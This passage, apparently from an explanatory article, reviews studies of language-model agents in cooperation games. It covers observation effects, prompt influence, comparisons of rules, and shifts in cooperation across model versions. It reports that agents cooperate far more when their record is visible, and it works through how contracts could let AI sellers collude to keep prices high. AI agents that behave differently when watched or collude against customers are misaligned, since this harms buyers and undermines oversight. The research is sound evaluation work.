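*CoopEval* partly tests whether cooperation depends on being observed. Its models cooperated in about 41% of moves in the prisoner's dilemma when each new partner could see their recent record, and in about 10% when they played a single round. But the single-round version also removed all later games, so a cleaner comparison would keep the changing partners and hide only the records.

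The prompt can affect any of these tests. *CoopEval* told its models to maximise their own points, so the models that defected were following instructions. Researchers who want to learn about a model's own tendencies would have to leave such goals out of the prompt or compare results across several goals.

### Comparing rules instead of certifying agents

Simple games still have advantages over realistic tasks. Their equilibria are known, so researchers can tell a mistake from a sensible choice. In the collective-risk game, one player has only 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences of moves, so Huynh and colleagues could check them all to find the best reply to each script, which would be impossible for a negotiation between two villages. Games are also easier to repeat. Those used by Kumar and colleagues typically ran 67 times faster than the scientific tasks and needed 38 times fewer tokens,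 the units of text that a model processes.

A third advantage is that researchers can keep the players and payoffs the same and change only the rules under which the players meet. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, argues that this is what platform designers need, since they may have little influence over the goals of the agents that use their platforms. In *CoopEval*, where a score of 1 means full cooperation, the average score was 0.07 in single games and 0.80 when agents could agree on contracts with payments that depended on their actions. Tewolde warns that the project has tested only one or two versions of each kind of rule.

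Using a tournament to compare two sets of rules is less demanding than using it to certify that an agent is cooperative. If a prompt inflates every model's cooperation rate by 20 percentage points under both sets of rules, the measured difference between the rules may still be right. To certify an agent, the rate itself must be right, and it must hold with other partners, tasks and prompts, and after model updates. In Affonso's data, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini, while Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57% over several versions.

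Comparisons of rules can also mislead, because new rules require new instructions and may not work for another mixture of agents. Tewolde points out that a rule that helps agents cooperate may also help them collude. In the pricing example, suppose the two sellers sign a contract under which anyone who charges $2 pays the other $101. If its rival charges $3, a seller now earns $150 by matching that price and $99 by undercutting it. If its rival charges $2, the seller earns $101 by charging $3 and $100 by charging $2. Each seller therefore does better by charging $3 whatever the other does, even if they never meet again.
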